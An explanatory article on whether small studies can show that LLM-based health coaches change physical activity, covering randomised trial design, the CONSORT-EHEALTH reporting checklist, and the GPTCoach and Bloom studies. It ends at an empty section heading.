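# Can small studies of LLM health coaches show that they change behaviour? Trial design and the CONSORT-EHEALTH reporting guidance

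## LLM health coaches and how their effects are tested

An LLM health coach is a chatbot, built on a large language model (LLM), that helps a person set, plan and keep health goals. An LLM is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to write a fitting continuation of the text it is given, which lets it hold a conversation. These coaches deal with exercise, sleep, diet or the management of a long-term illness, and some are now consumer products. Google moved its coach out of preview in May 2026 and sells it as part of a $9.99-a-month subscription. More than 500,000 people sent feedback during the preview, according to Google (2026).

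The main argument for LLM health coaches is cost. One in four adults worldwide, and nearly half of Americans, get less physical activity than guidelines recommend. Human coaching helps, but it is too expensive to offer to everyone who might benefit. A chatbot could reach them cheaply, but that doesn't mean it would get them to move more, and many studies of that question are small.

### What the coach does

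*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes an iPhone app whose chatbot begins by introducing the programme and checking that the person wants to take part. It asks why they want to be more active, what they have tried before, what gets in the way and what they have access to. Then it proposes a plan for the coming week and asks what the person thinks of it. The plan sets the frequency, intensity, duration and type of activity, such as a moderate 20-minute walk at 8 a.m. on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The chatbot and the person also discuss likely obstacles and set a time for the next check-in.

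A week later, the chatbot and the person review what happened, using the person's own account and the data from their watch. If the person kept to the plan, the chatbot offers praise, asks what helped and may suggest doing slightly more. If not, it discusses motives and obstacles again and proposes something simpler or a different time of day. Google describes much the same sequence for its product, which starts with a conversation about goals, routine, equipment and injuries and then provides a weekly plan.

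The watch data reach the model as text. *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Vainio and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an earlier system from the same Stanford group, describes the process. To get step counts, the model issues a request that names the measure and the dates. The software returns a written summary with a line for each day, such as 22,728 steps on 1 March and 2,528 on 2 March, which the model can use in its next reply. The model sometimes used the data well but at other times failed to include them in its advice at all.

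Older health chatbots follow rules to pick each reply from a list written in advance, and the user often answers by choosing from a menu. This gives researchers a great deal of control, since they can read every sentence the chatbot could send. But such a chatbot has little to offer a person who types that their knee has been bad since they moved house and the local pool has closed. An LLM composes a new reply from the conversation so far, so it can respond to both problems, but nobody can check all its replies beforehand. GPT-4, the model behind GPTCoach, had a strong tendency to give unsolicited advice. The developers therefore wrote chains of instructions to keep it to motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for change.

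Many systems combine generated text with fixed rules. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of LLM chatbots for diabetes, obesity, heart disease and related conditions. In 30 of them, the chatbot told people how to do something, and 23 of those 30 used only generated text for this. All six chatbots that had users track their own behaviour used fixed rules for the tracking. Only three of the 38 included any goal setting or planning, which suggests that much of what these chatbots do is explain things. The true number may be higher than three, because many developers did not publish their full instructions to the model.

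### Technology probes

Much of the research on LLM coaches comes from human-computer interaction, where researchers often want to know what to build next. One of their tools is the technology probe, which Hutchinson, Mackay and colleagues (2003) introduced in *Technology Probes*, a paper about designing for families. They gave it three purposes: to learn what people need and want in their own surroundings, to test the technology outside the laboratory, and to give users and researchers ideas for new technology.

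One of their two probes was a screen that let relatives in different houses leave each other handwritten notes. An American family wrote more than 120 notes in six weeks. Both sets of grandparents could see every note, but they wrote only to the parents and children, never to each other. Many notes were about arrangements such as picking up the children. Hutchinson and colleagues thought interviews would probably not have revealed habits like the grandparents', and they went on to design tools for family coordination.

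Hutchinson and colleagues set no sample size. Their own study covered four families across nine households, and a probe study hardly needs more, since one household's odd habit can be enough to suggest a design. A probe does not measure how much the technology changed anyone. The method takes change as a premise: "We assume that the probes will change the behavior of our users." The study had no comparison families without a probe and did not need any for its purposes.

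They also insisted that a probe "is not a prototype" and that it should be simple, stay the same throughout the trial and then be discarded. Later researchers have been less strict. Jörke and colleagues call GPTCoach a technology probe, although it is a fairly elaborate system that 16 people each used in one supervised session. In this looser sense, a technology probe is a working prototype that researchers give to a few people to learn how they use it and what to design next.

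### What counts as an effect

A coach's effect on behaviour is the difference between what a person does with the coach and what the same person would have done over the same period with the comparison, such as a plain step counter. Suppose an invented user, Maria, averages 5,800 steps a day before she starts using an invented coach, Pacer, in January, and 7,000 by April. Suppose also that she would have reached 6,500 by April with a plain step counter, because the evenings were lighter and she joined the study when she was ready to be more active. Pacer's effect on Maria is then 500 of the 1,200 daily steps she gained.

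Let Y(1) be the number of steps a person would take with the coach, and Y(0) the number they would take with the step counter. The effect of the coach on that person, compared with the step counter, is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both numbers for Maria, so the effect on her remains unknown.

A study can estimate the average effect over a group if chance alone decides who gets the coach. The people who get it are then a random sample of everyone in the study, so their average estimates the average Y(1) for the whole group. Likewise, the average for the people with the step counter estimates the average Y(0). Subtracting the second average from the first estimates the average effect. Motivation, bad knees and other influences do not bias this estimate, even if nobody measured or thought of them, because they cannot affect who gets the coach. If people choose for themselves, this reasoning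 fails, because those who pick the coach may be the ones who were about to start walking anyway.

Random assignment does not guarantee that the groups in any one trial will match. Among 20 people, two keen runners may end up in the same group. The estimated effect is right on average across all possible assignments, but in a small study any single assignment can give an estimate that is far off.

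### How a randomised trial works

A randomised controlled trial puts this reasoning into practice. The most common form has two groups running side by side, and it is the main concern of the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the general checklist for reporting randomised trials. (An extension, CONSORT-EHEALTH, covers web and mobile interventions.) A trial of Pacer might go like this:

1. The researchers write down who may take part, for example adults who own a smartphone and exercise for less than 150 minutes a week. They record each person's steps for a fortnight.
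2. A computer assigns each person by chance to Pacer or to the comparator, meaning whatever the control group receives. Here that is a step counter with no chat. Nobody who enrols participants can foresee or alter the result.
3. Both groups carry on for the same 12 weeks. The researchers then measure everyone's steps in the same way, including those of people who have stopped using the app.
4. The researchers compare everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, whatever they actually used. This is an intention-to-treat analysis.

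The last step counts even someone who deleted Pacer in the second week as part of the Pacer group, because leaving out people who quit can make a useless coach look effective. Suppose that Pacer does nothing, and that each group of 100 contains 60 keen people who walk 8,000 steps a day and 40 others who walk 5,000. Both groups average 6,800. If the 40 others in the Pacer group give up on it and the researchers leave them out, that group's average rises to 8,000, and Pacer appears to add 1,200 steps a day.

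An analysis that keeps every participant measures the effect of being given the coach, which will often be smaller than the effect of using it faithfully. But the effect of being given the coach is the relevant figure for a health service deciding whether to offer it.

### The ladder of claims

Researchers who test a coach may be making any of several claims, and it is easy to confuse them. The claims form a rough hierarchy, and an invented sentence about Pacer illustrates each level.

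| Rung | Claim | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coach follows its method | In 90 of 100 conversations, Pacer asked about the person's goals before it gave any advice. |
| 2 | People like it | Users rated Pacer 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness. |
| 3 | People keep using it | Twelve weeks in, 60% of users still opened Pacer every week. |
| 4 | Beliefs change | People given Pacer became more confident that they could exercise in a busy week than people given a step counter. |
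| 5 | Behaviour changes | At 12 weeks, people given Pacer walked 500 more steps a day than people given a step counter. |
| 6 | Health improves | After a year, average blood pressure was lower among people given Pacer than among people given a step counter. |

Researchers can establish the first three with a single group of users and no control group, using transcripts, a questionnaire and the app's logs. The other three are claims that the coach made a difference. As with Maria's 1,200 steps, a rise within one group can't show that the coach caused it.

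A coach that improves one outcome may not improve another. People may enjoy a chatbot for months and walk no more than they would have without it. The Bloom study compared the app with a version that had no LLM. Users of the LLM version had stronger beliefs that their activity was doing them good, but Jörke and colleagues saw no advantage in the activity itself.

Most published studies use weaker forms of evaluation. *Evaluation Strategies for Large Language Model-Based Models in Exercise and Health Coaching* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 studies published between March 2023 and July 2025, found by searching six databases. Sixteen relied on human ratings, typically expert scores or user surveys. Eight used automated measures, such as accuracy on test questions, and some studies used both. One study found ChatGPT's exercise recommendations to be 90.7% accurate but only 41.2% comprehensive.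 In another, people rated the personalisation of their exercise plans 5.83 out of 7. A few of the systems do very little coaching. For example, one counts repetitions in exercise videos, and another extracts exercises from clinical notes.

None of the 20 studies looked at lasting behaviour change or physical improvement. Lai and colleagues list what each study measured, and the list includes no change in exercise, weight or fitness. They excluded commercial products such as WHOOP Coach because these lacked public documentation, so companies may have better evidence than journals have published.

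Lai and colleagues also scored each study for rigour from 0 to 5. Two totals in their table do not match the entries beside them, and correcting those totals raises the median from the published 2.5 to 3. A high score does not show which rung a study reached. Studies earn points for a realistic setting, real user data, validated questionnaires, a check that raters agree, and a comparison of some kind. The GPTCoach study earned all five points but did not measure whether its 16 users became more active.

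Two later reviews found only a few studies at the higher levels of evaluation. *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* (Incze, Khademioore and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 studies of how the wording of instructions affects a coach, most of them in mental health. Ten assessed the quality of the chatbot's output, and one measured clinical outcomes. Seven of the 12 were simulations with no real users.

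Zhao and colleagues included 19 studies in which patients, experts or other people used or judged a chatbot. Ten of these reported whether people found the chatbot acceptable or satisfying, four reported knowledge or confidence, four reported behaviour, and three reported a physical or health measure. Only one of the four studies that reported behaviour randomly assigned its participants. It was a Malaysian weight-management trial with 160 adults.

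## What CONSORT-EHEALTH asks for and its standing today

The CONSORT-EHEALTH checklist extends CONSORT to web and mobile health products, and covers matters that hardly arise with pills. Readers who know a drug's name and dose know what the patients took, but they learn much less from an app's name. Pacer, the invented coach, might run on a different model in June than it did in January, with new instructions and twice as many reminders. People can also stop opening an app whenever they like, and researchers won't know unless somebody keeps logs.

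### How the checklist came about

The checklist dates from 2011, well before LLM coaches existed. Gunther Eysenbach, the editor and publisher of the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), led the work. *CONSORT-EHEALTH* (Eysenbach, 2011) counted 582 randomised trials of internet interventions in PubMed, an index of medical papers, as of October 2010. The trials had appeared in 263 journals, and their level of detail varied widely. JMIR had published 37, more than any other journal.

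Eysenbach applied to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research for money to hold a consensus workshop. The agency refused, partly because it was unclear "why journal editors [private sector] need funding to complete this project". The group therefore did most of the work online, with one short session at a conference in Sydney.

The group started from CONSORT's 25 items and drafted 53 additions, called subitems. It drew ideas from the literature and from what JMIR's referees most often found missing from manuscripts. Each subitem has a Roman numeral, so 5-iii is the third addition to CONSORT's item 5. The group also added two new items, X26 on ethics and X27 on conflicts of interest.

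Fifty-five people then rated the subitems in an online survey, held between April and June 2011, on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (essential). A subitem became "essential" if at least half of them gave it a 5, and "highly recommended" if fewer than half did but at least half gave it a 4 or a 5. The group dropped the only subitem that scored lower, which was on how a study displays the names of its institutions to possible participants. That left 17 essential subitems and 35 highly recommended ones.

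This was not a demanding test. The voters were volunteers, 52 of the 53 draft items were kept, and 28 votes were enough to make an item essential. For comparison, 317 people took part in the first of three survey rounds for the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, and 30 experts then debated the results for two days. Eysenbach's article is also an editorial, published without peer review in the journal he edited and published, according to its conflict-of-interest note.

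Most of the subitems are still sensible, but the two labels deserve little weight. JMIR's *CONSORT-EHEALTH (V 1.6.1)*, the form that authors fill in, marks mandatory entries with a red star. One starred subitem covers including a term such as "web-based" or "mobile" in the title. The subitems on the product's version and on how the researchers measured use have no star, although the version matters much more than the title for an LLM coach.

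### What authors have to report

The form follows the order of a journal article, from title to funding. For each entry, authors paste in the relevant passage of their manuscript or explain why the entry does not apply. This order makes it hard to see how much of the list makes sense without randomisation, so the table below sorts the main entries by the kind of study they suit.

| Kind of study | Entries | What the authors report |
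|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation | 2a-i, 2a-ii | The problem, the type of product and what researchers already know about it |
| Any evaluation | 5-i, X27-i | Who developed, sponsors and owns the product, and whether the same people are evaluating it |
| Any evaluation | 5-ii to 5-vi | How it came about, its version and updates, checks on its content, code or screenshots, and an archived copy |
| Any evaluation | 5-vii to 5-xii | How people got access, its features and theory, recommended use, human help, reminders, and extra training or support |
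| Any study in which people use the product | 4a, 15-i | Who could take part, how the researchers recruited and briefed them, and their age, education and computer skills |
| Any study in which people use the product | 6a-ii, 17a-i | How the researchers defined and measured use, and how much use there was |
| Any study in which people use the product | 6a-iii, 19-ii | What participants thought of it, and why some did not use it as intended |
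| Any study in which people use the product | 19, 19-i | Harms, including breaches of privacy and technical faults |
| Any study in which people use the product | X26 | Ethics approval, consent and safety measures |
| Randomised trials | 7a, 7a-i | How the researchers chose the sample size, and whether they allowed for dropout |
| Randomised trials | 8a to 10 | How they assigned people by chance and concealed the assignments in advance |
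| Randomised trials | 11a, 11a-i, 11a-ii | Who knew which group a participant was in, and whether participants knew which product was the one of interest |
| Randomised trials | 12a-i, 13a, 13b | How many people each group lost, and how the analysis dealt with missing data |
| Randomised trials | 16, 16-ii, 18-i | Whether everyone counted in the group to which chance assigned them, with a warning on any comparison of users only |
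| Randomised trials | 17a, 17b | The result in each group, and the size and precision of the difference |

Item 5 is where the checklist departs furthest from its parent. CONSORT had a single sentence on the intervention, under which authors had to describe it in enough detail for others to replicate it. CONSORT-EHEALTH adds 12 subitems. The voters made four of them essential: access, features and theory, reminders, and other support given alongside the product. The form notes that all 12 may suit other designs too, so the developers of a coach could follow them even for a study with 16 users and no control group. (What they involve for an LLM is a subject of its own, taken up later.)

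The subitems on publishing code and keeping an archived copy were controversial from the start, because some products are commercial and their owners do not want to reveal how they work. Eysenbach accepted that authors might keep their code private, but he still expected enough detail for others to replicate or disprove the main findings. In his view, a report without that detail is not scientific research and belongs in a trade journal.

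The entries on use, feedback and harms require participants and some records, but no control group. They can be fiddly to complete. For example, a study that reports an average of 25 minutes per session with a coach also needs to state how much idle time ends a session, because someone who leaves the app open overnight could otherwise appear to be its heaviest user. Harm has a wide meaning here, so a coach sending one person's weight to another would count even if nobody got hurt.

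Entries 17a to 22, on results and discussion, complete the list. Under 17a, authors give the result for each group, the estimated effect and its precision, usually as a 95% confidence interval. For Pacer, that might be 500 extra steps a day with an interval from −300 to 1,300. The interval is roughly the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and this one includes zero. For outcomes with only two possible values, 17b recommends both absolute and relative figures. If 15% of people with Pacer reach the recommended weekly activity and 10% of the control group do, the difference is 5 percentage points, or a relative increase of 50%, which on its own would make the coach seem more effective than it is.

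Item 18 separates planned analyses from those the researchers thought of later. Item 20 covers limitations, and according to its subitem, digital trials often look at many outcomes, which makes false positives more likely. If researchers test a useless coach on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Under item 21, authors discuss what would be different in ordinary use. For example, trial staff may have phoned participants to remind them to open the app, but people who download it at home won't get those calls.

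Item 22 covers interpretation. Authors restate their questions and answer them, starting with the primary outcome (the main measure, chosen in advance) and how much participants used the intervention. This order makes it harder to open the discussion with the one questionnaire that happened to show a good result.

### When it applies to a small study

Eysenbach made the checklist mandatory only for randomised trials. JMIR's current instructions also exempt trial protocols, requiring the form only with papers that present results. The checklist is therefore not mandatory for a technology probe such as Jörke and colleagues' GPTCoach study, which randomised nobody, and the lack of a random sequence is not a fault in their paper.

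A good part of the CONSORT-EHEALTH checklist does not apply to non-randomised studies. Ester, Eisele and colleagues (2021), in *Current Evidence and Directions for Future Research in eHealth Physical Activity Interventions*, scored 67 studies of digital exercise programmes for people with cancer against the checklist. They found that 15.5% of the items did not apply to the randomised trials. The figure was 32.4% for the non-randomised studies, so about two-thirds of the checklist was still relevant to them.

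JMIR's rule depends on a study's design, but a reader also has to look at the claim. Suppose 20 people use Pacer for a month, with no control group, and its developers write that Pacer made them more active. To support that claim, which is on the fifth rung of the ladder, the developers would have to answer all the questions in the last part of the table, such as what the comparison was and how precise the estimate is. They cannot answer them, so the claim is unsupported whether or not any journal required a form. If they write only that people liked Pacer and used it most days, the rest of the table is enough to assess the claim.

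Authors who claim an effect need to follow the checklist even if no editor enforces it, because its items on randomised trials mostly cover what readers would have to know before believing such a claim.

The form also has a compulsory question on whether a trial is a "pilot/feasibility" trial or "fully powered". A fully powered trial has enough participants for a good chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers care about, while a pilot tests whether a larger trial is practical. CONSORT has a separate extension for pilots. An earlier question on the form is whether the product was effective, with answers that range from "yes" to "inconclusive". That question has no warning against choosing "yes" on the basis of a 20-person pilot.

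Pilot trials also have to be registered. Medical journals expect researchers to enter a trial in a public registry before they recruit anyone, so that they can't quietly change the main outcome afterwards. The rule covers any study that assigns people to a health-related intervention to evaluate its effects on health outcomes, which include behaviour such as exercise. Many digital health researchers had not understood this. Of the first 67 trials submitted with the checklist, only 46 had a registration number, and some authors explained that they hadn't registered because their trial was just a pilot.

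### Why full reporting is not enough

Thorough reporting does not make a weak study stronger. Suppose Pacer's developers randomise 12 people, lose five of them, and ask the remaining seven to recall how much they walked. They could still satisfy every item on the checklist by carefully reporting all of this, including the version of Pacer, the reminders, the five losses, and the fact that the sample was everyone they could find. The report would be valuable because it would show readers exactly why they should not rely on the result.

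The *CONSORT 2025 statement* warns that it is "not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument". CONSORT-EHEALTH is more ambitious, as one of the two goals on its form is to provide a basis for appraising a trial "in terms of validity", meaning how far its design and conduct justify its conclusions. This is reasonable if it means that readers can use the information to judge the trial for themselves, but counting the completed entries and treating the total as a grade would be a mistake.

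Ester and colleagues' review includes assessments of both reporting and risk of bias, and the randomised trials did better on reporting. They reported a respectable 71.4% of the applicable CONSORT-EHEALTH items on average, but 41 of the 45 had a high risk of bias on a separate tool, which covers randomisation, departures from the planned intervention, missing data, measurement and selective reporting. That tool is strict because the worst of the five ratings becomes the rating for the whole trial. A more lenient rule would have narrowed the gap, but most of these trials would probably still not have been rated sound.

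A completed form doesn't guarantee full reporting either. In February 2025, William Douglas Evans of George Washington University filled one in for a trial of social media posts against vaping, with 8,347 participants. The paper covered only the design and the baseline survey, so it was fair to mark the entries on results as not relevant. But Evans also marked nine of the 12 subitems on the intervention as not relevant, including its version and how participants got access to it, which a paper on a trial's design would be expected to cover. In reply to a question at the end of the form, Evans reported making no changes to the manuscript.

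### Whether it has improved reporting

The first evidence came from JMIR itself. A second paper titled *CONSORT-EHEALTH* (Eysenbach, 2013) described a pilot with 67 randomised trials whose authors completed the form between August 2011 and November 2012. They took between one and 16 hours to complete it and make any changes to their manuscripts. Forty-eight reported minor changes and four reported major ones. Forty-two thought the manuscript had improved, eight thought it had improved a little, and nine saw no improvement.

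Some of the changes were useful. Authors added power calculations, diagrams of how use declined over time, and descriptions of bugs they had fixed during the trial. One made it clearer which results came only from people who had completed the programme. Other authors found the process tiresome. One wrote "What a stupid exercise!", and another considered the effort "considerably greater than the degree of improvement".

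The pilot can't support Eysenbach's conclusion that the checklist had a significant impact on the quality of reports. It had no comparison group, and authors rated their own manuscripts on a form that went to the journal they hoped would publish them. This evidence is comparable to the second rung on the ladder of claims for health coaches, that most users liked the coach.

Koneska and her co-authors later provided something closer to a test. Koneska, Appelbe and colleagues (2020), in *Usage Metrics of Web-Based Interventions Evaluated in Randomized Controlled Trials*, took a random sample of 100 trials from the 812 they had found up to the end of 2017. Of the 68 published after 2011, only 26 included the checklist. They then looked at whether each trial reported any data on use:

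| Trials | Reported data on use |
|---|---|
| Published up to 2011 | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| Published after 2011, with the checklist | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| Published after 2011, without the checklist | 38 of 42 (90%) |

There is no sign of improvement here, and no real sign of harm either, since the last two rows differ by only one or two trials. Nearly all trials already reported some data on use before the checklist existed, so there was little room for improvement on this point, but far more on the details. Of the 90 trials with data on use, 49 did not state how they had recorded it, although subitem 6a-ii covers this, and only four mentioned any check that the records were reliable.

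More recent studies have similar gaps. *An Evaluation of the Evidence on Mobile Health Applications for Mental Health* (2025), a review of apps for people involved with the justice system, used the checklist to score the studies it found. Introductions scored very well, but most studies gave no reason for their sample size. Results sections scored lowest, mainly because they lacked details on participant flow, demographics and app use. These are among the details a reader most needs to judge a claim about behaviour.

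The evidence for the general CONSORT checklist is more encouraging. In a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, cited in the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, journals that endorse CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items than journals that do not. Endorsing journals may also have stricter editors, so the checklist might not account for all of the difference.

### Its standing in 2026

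Eysenbach expected to publish version 2.0 in early 2013. He had called the checklist "very much a living document" and thought it would need updating far more often than guidelines for treatments that change less, such as acupuncture. The 2013 paper still contained plans for the new version, including merging the subitems on code and archiving.

Version 2.0 does not seem to have appeared. In June 2026, JMIR's instructions still directed authors to version 1.6, and the form still describes the checklist as in "a formative stage". JMIR now requires a diagram showing how many people keep using the product over time, which the 2011 vote had left as highly recommended. The EQUATOR Network's library of reporting guidelines lists only the 2011 article for *CONSORT-EHEALTH*. In 2026, EQUATOR added a separate guideline, by Weirauch, Mainz and colleagues, for digital health products that developers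 design and evaluate together with users.

The checklist is old but still in use, and small trials can follow it. *Effects of Commercial Exergames vs. Traditional Indoor Exercise on Mood* (2026), which reports a trial with 30 older adults, 15 in each group, follows both CONSORT-EHEALTH and CONSORT 2025.

Following both CONSORT and CONSORT-EHEALTH takes some care because CONSORT has changed since the extension was written. CONSORT 2025 replaced the 2010 version and has 30 items, seven of them new. The new items cover how authors assessed harms, whom they included in each analysis and how they handled missing data. The intervention is item 5 in CONSORT-EHEALTH but item 13 in CONSORT 2025, where item 5 covers funding and conflicts of interest.

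For a health coach, the most useful addition is probably item 24a, which covers how the researchers actually delivered the intervention and the comparator. This includes adherence, or how far participants used the product as intended, and fidelity, or whether delivery followed the plan. If a coach is meant to practise motivational interviewing, a fidelity report would show how often it did so and how often it lectured participants instead. CONSORT-EHEALTH already had entries on use, but the general checklist now covers adherence in every kind of trial.

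The CONSORT group intends to update the extensions to match the new list and recommends using the existing versions until then. It names 19 extensions as examples, but CONSORT-EHEALTH is not among them, so it's uncertain whether anyone will update it.

CONSORT-AI is not among the 19 either. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents it as an extension of CONSORT 2010 for trials in which the intervention has an AI component, which includes randomised trials of LLM coaches. Its topics include the AI system's inputs and outputs, how people interact with the system, and the errors it makes. Like CONSORT-EHEALTH, it predates the current generation of chatbots.

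The newest of these guidelines is about chatbots but covers a different kind of study. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, was published in six journals at once in 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network. It is for studies that evaluate the health advice chatbots give, typically by asking them a set of questions and having experts grade the answers. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (2026), which used 44 questions about vitamin D deficiency in children, summarises CHART's main points. Researchers should identify the model, explain how they developed and submitted their questions, state the standard they used to judge the answers, keep the answers, and report any that could cause harm. Identifying the model matters because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name.

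Such studies are on the lowest rung of the ladder. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* (2026), which used CHART, put 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis to five chatbots and graded the replies on criteria including safety, accuracy and empathy. It involved no patients and did not assess behaviour change or clinical outcomes. Researchers running a trial of an LLM coach would still benefit from following CHART's guidance on identifying the model and keeping its replies, but for the trial itself they need CONSORT 2025, together with CONSORT-EHEALTH and CONSORT-AI.

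## Two small studies: GPTCoach and Bloom

Bloom's chatbot builds on GPTCoach. The Stanford researchers were open that neither study was meant to prove that their coach makes people more active, so the two papers are good test cases for what a small study can support.

### GPTCoach: one conversation each

For *Supporting Physical Activity Behavior Change with LLM-Based Conversational Agents*, Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues (2024) first held hour-long interviews with 12 health professionals and 10 possible users. The professionals included health coaches, personal trainers and physical therapists, and the possible users ranged from sedentary office workers to a professional athlete.

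The professionals agreed that a coach should help clients find their own solutions rather than give unsolicited advice. "We're not advice givers", one said. Most thought fitness tracker data was useful for keeping people accountable, but less useful for harder problems such as a lack of confidence. Six of the 12 professionals had been peer counsellors in an earlier study of a rule-based chatbot, so their agreement may partly reflect similar training.

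GPTCoach carries out the first conversation of Active Choices, an established Stanford programme that human coaches usually deliver by phone. This conversation, like Bloom's, starts with questions about the client and leads to a goal. In the full programme, shorter conversations follow every few weeks for six months or more. The researchers left these out because they wanted to supervise every exchange in case the model produced something harmful.

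Sixteen adults aged 21 to 71 took part. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists, social media advertisements, earlier studies and personal connections. All had iPhones, nine also had an Apple Watch, and all but one said they wanted to become more active. Each uploaded three months of health data and then spent an hour with a researcher, in person or on Zoom, thinking aloud while they chatted with GPTCoach. The hour ended with interview questions and a survey.

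### How well GPTCoach followed its method

To check whether GPTCoach practised motivational interviewing, Jörke and colleagues hired six trained coders through an agency that also evaluates human therapists. The coders used ten categories to label what the chatbot did in each message, and each transcript was coded three separate times. Seven of the categories, such as asking questions and affirming the client's strengths, fit the method. Giving information is neutral, while confronting people and persuading them without permission go against the method.

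Only 6.7% of the labels went against it and 31.1% were for giving information, so about 62% fit. The coders' agreement averaged 0.79, where 1 is perfect, but was as low as 0.44 for one measure.

In the 2024 preprint, an LLM did the coding, and about 16% of its labels marked departures from the method. The LLM used a different set of categories, so both figures could be right. Still, the gap shows that even a claim on the lowest rung of the ladder, that a coach follows its method, can depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

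The percentages also leave out much about quality. One experienced coder thought GPTCoach's scores resembled those of counsellors still in training. When people talked about wanting to change, it tended to encourage or advise them, where a skilled counsellor would have drawn out more of their reasons. Its messages were also two to three times as long as theirs.

The researchers then compared GPTCoach with GPT-4 running on basic instructions alone. They took the opening of each of the 16 conversations and added ten invented replies, each about a different obstacle to exercise. This gave them 160 unfinished conversations, and they had both systems write the next message in every one. A coder who did not know which system had written which message labelled all 320:

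| Share of messages that contain | GPTCoach | GPT-4 with basic instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A question | 98.1% | 20.0% |
| Persuasion without permission | 8.1% | 43.1% |

This is strong evidence that the extra instructions changed how the chatbot behaves, because researchers can give two chatbots the same conversation and compare the replies directly. Nobody can directly compare the steps Maria would have taken with and without Pacer. The main weakness is that the test covered only an early point in the conversation. In the real sessions, GPTCoach departed from the method mostly later, once it had moved from asking questions to giving advice.

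### What users thought, and what they did next

On a scale from 1 to 5, users gave GPTCoach average scores of 4.8 for feeling supported, 4.8 for feeling comfortable sharing concerns, and 4.6 for receiving personalised advice. It scored lower for using their data in a relevant way (3.9) and giving them new insights (3.7). Some users were shown a chart with no explanation, and some wanted a more detailed plan than they got.

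These ratings are probably a little generous, because people gave them straight after an hour with a member of the research team, and some had joined the study through personal connections. The pattern is still informative, since politeness would not obviously make people rate the chatbot lower on data in particular.

Users also gave an average rating of 4.0 for feeling more motivated to change. One user said of the plan on the screen that "there's no reason I shouldn't do it", but nobody recorded whether that user followed it.

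The study could not have detected an effect on behaviour because all the activity data came from the three months before the session. Data from the three months after it would have shown any change in people's activity but, as with Maria's extra steps, not how much of that change was due to the coach.

Jörke and colleagues did not claim to show that GPTCoach changes behaviour. They found promising evidence that it could follow a coaching programme in a supportive tone, and more mixed evidence on its use of data. They named the lack of long-term use as a primary limitation. They also argued that a system that handles the first conversation well is likely to handle the follow-ups well. That is plausible, but we can't infer from it whether anyone will exercise more.

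The abstract of the 2024 GPTCoach preprint describes the study as a "technology probe", while the abstract of the version published in 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, describes it as a "lab study". The main text of the later version uses both terms. "Lab study" is arguably more accurate, since technology probes were originally meant for people's homes and other everyday surroundings. Under either label, the study can support only the claims that GPTCoach largely follows its method and that people liked it.

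### Bloom: four weeks and a control group

After studying single conversations with GPTCoach, the researchers tested Bloom over four weeks of everyday use. Bloom's chatbot, Beebo, adds weekly check-ins to the opening conversation. The study ran in May and June 2025 and compared the full app with a version that had no LLM features.

Jörke and colleagues advertised on social media and survey platforms and wrote to people from earlier studies. They report what happened at each stage:

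| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Completed the screening questionnaire | 2,397 |
| Were eligible | 342 |
| Received an invitation | 188 |
| Enrolled | 56 |
| Stayed beyond the first week and made up the final sample | 54 |

To be eligible, people needed an iPhone and an Apple Watch that they had worn regularly for three months. They also had to have low or moderate activity levels and be at least thinking about exercising more. The researchers then chose whom to invite so as to balance gender, ethnicity, age, education and income.

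About one in 43 of the people who completed the questionnaire enrolled, which limits whom the results apply to. The participants were richer and better educated than the general population, and 15 of the 54 reported incomes of $150,000 or more. They were also willing to do two long sessions, the main surveys and a check-up call, which took about three hours and 40 minutes in total, as well as weekly surveys. The low enrolment does not bias the comparison between the two versions of the app, because participants were randomly assigned to a version after they enrolled.

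Participants received between $126 and $250, depending partly on how many surveys they completed. Payment and regular contact with researchers may have encouraged both groups to exercise. Jörke and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they saw are probably larger than the app would produce in ordinary use.

The researchers used block randomisation, assigning people in small batches to keep the groups close in size. Twenty-six people got the full app and 28 got the version without an LLM. The paper describes the assignment in one sentence, without giving the block size or explaining who could see the next assignment. CONSORT-EHEALTH covers both points because a researcher who can guess the next assignment might, even unconsciously, enrol a keen person when the new app is due. Nothing suggests that this happened with Bloom, but a reader can't rule it out.

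### What the Bloom study tested

Jörke and colleagues had three hypotheses about physical activity, which they measured with the watches:

1. People in the study would be more active during the four weeks than in the three months before.
2. Activity would rise more in the group with the LLM than in the group without it.
3. Over the four weeks, activity would fall away more slowly in the group with the LLM.

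The first hypothesis could be true even if the LLM contributed nothing, since both groups had an app, a weekly plan and researchers checking on them. The researchers included it to confirm that people's behaviour had changed before comparing the groups. Only the other two hypotheses concern the LLM's effect on behaviour.

Even these were secondary. The authors describe their comparison as "formative, exploratory, and primarily design-oriented", and state that they did not design the study to establish a statistically significant difference between the groups. They chose their sample to get a good mix of people to interview, and they treat their results on the second and third hypotheses as a guide for larger trials.

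Both groups became more active, but the study did not show a difference between them. The average increase was somewhat larger without the LLM, and activity seemed to hold up slightly better over the four weeks with it, but chance could easily explain both patterns. The LLM could have increased activity, reduced it or had no effect, so it would be wrong to cite Bloom as evidence either that LLM coaching makes people more active or that it doesn't work.

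The Bloom paper suggests that the LLM may improve people's attitudes to exercise more than their immediate behaviour, and that greater activity might follow later. This is a reasonable idea to test, but the study ended after four weeks, so it cannot show whether better attitudes lead to more exercise.

### What the interviews added

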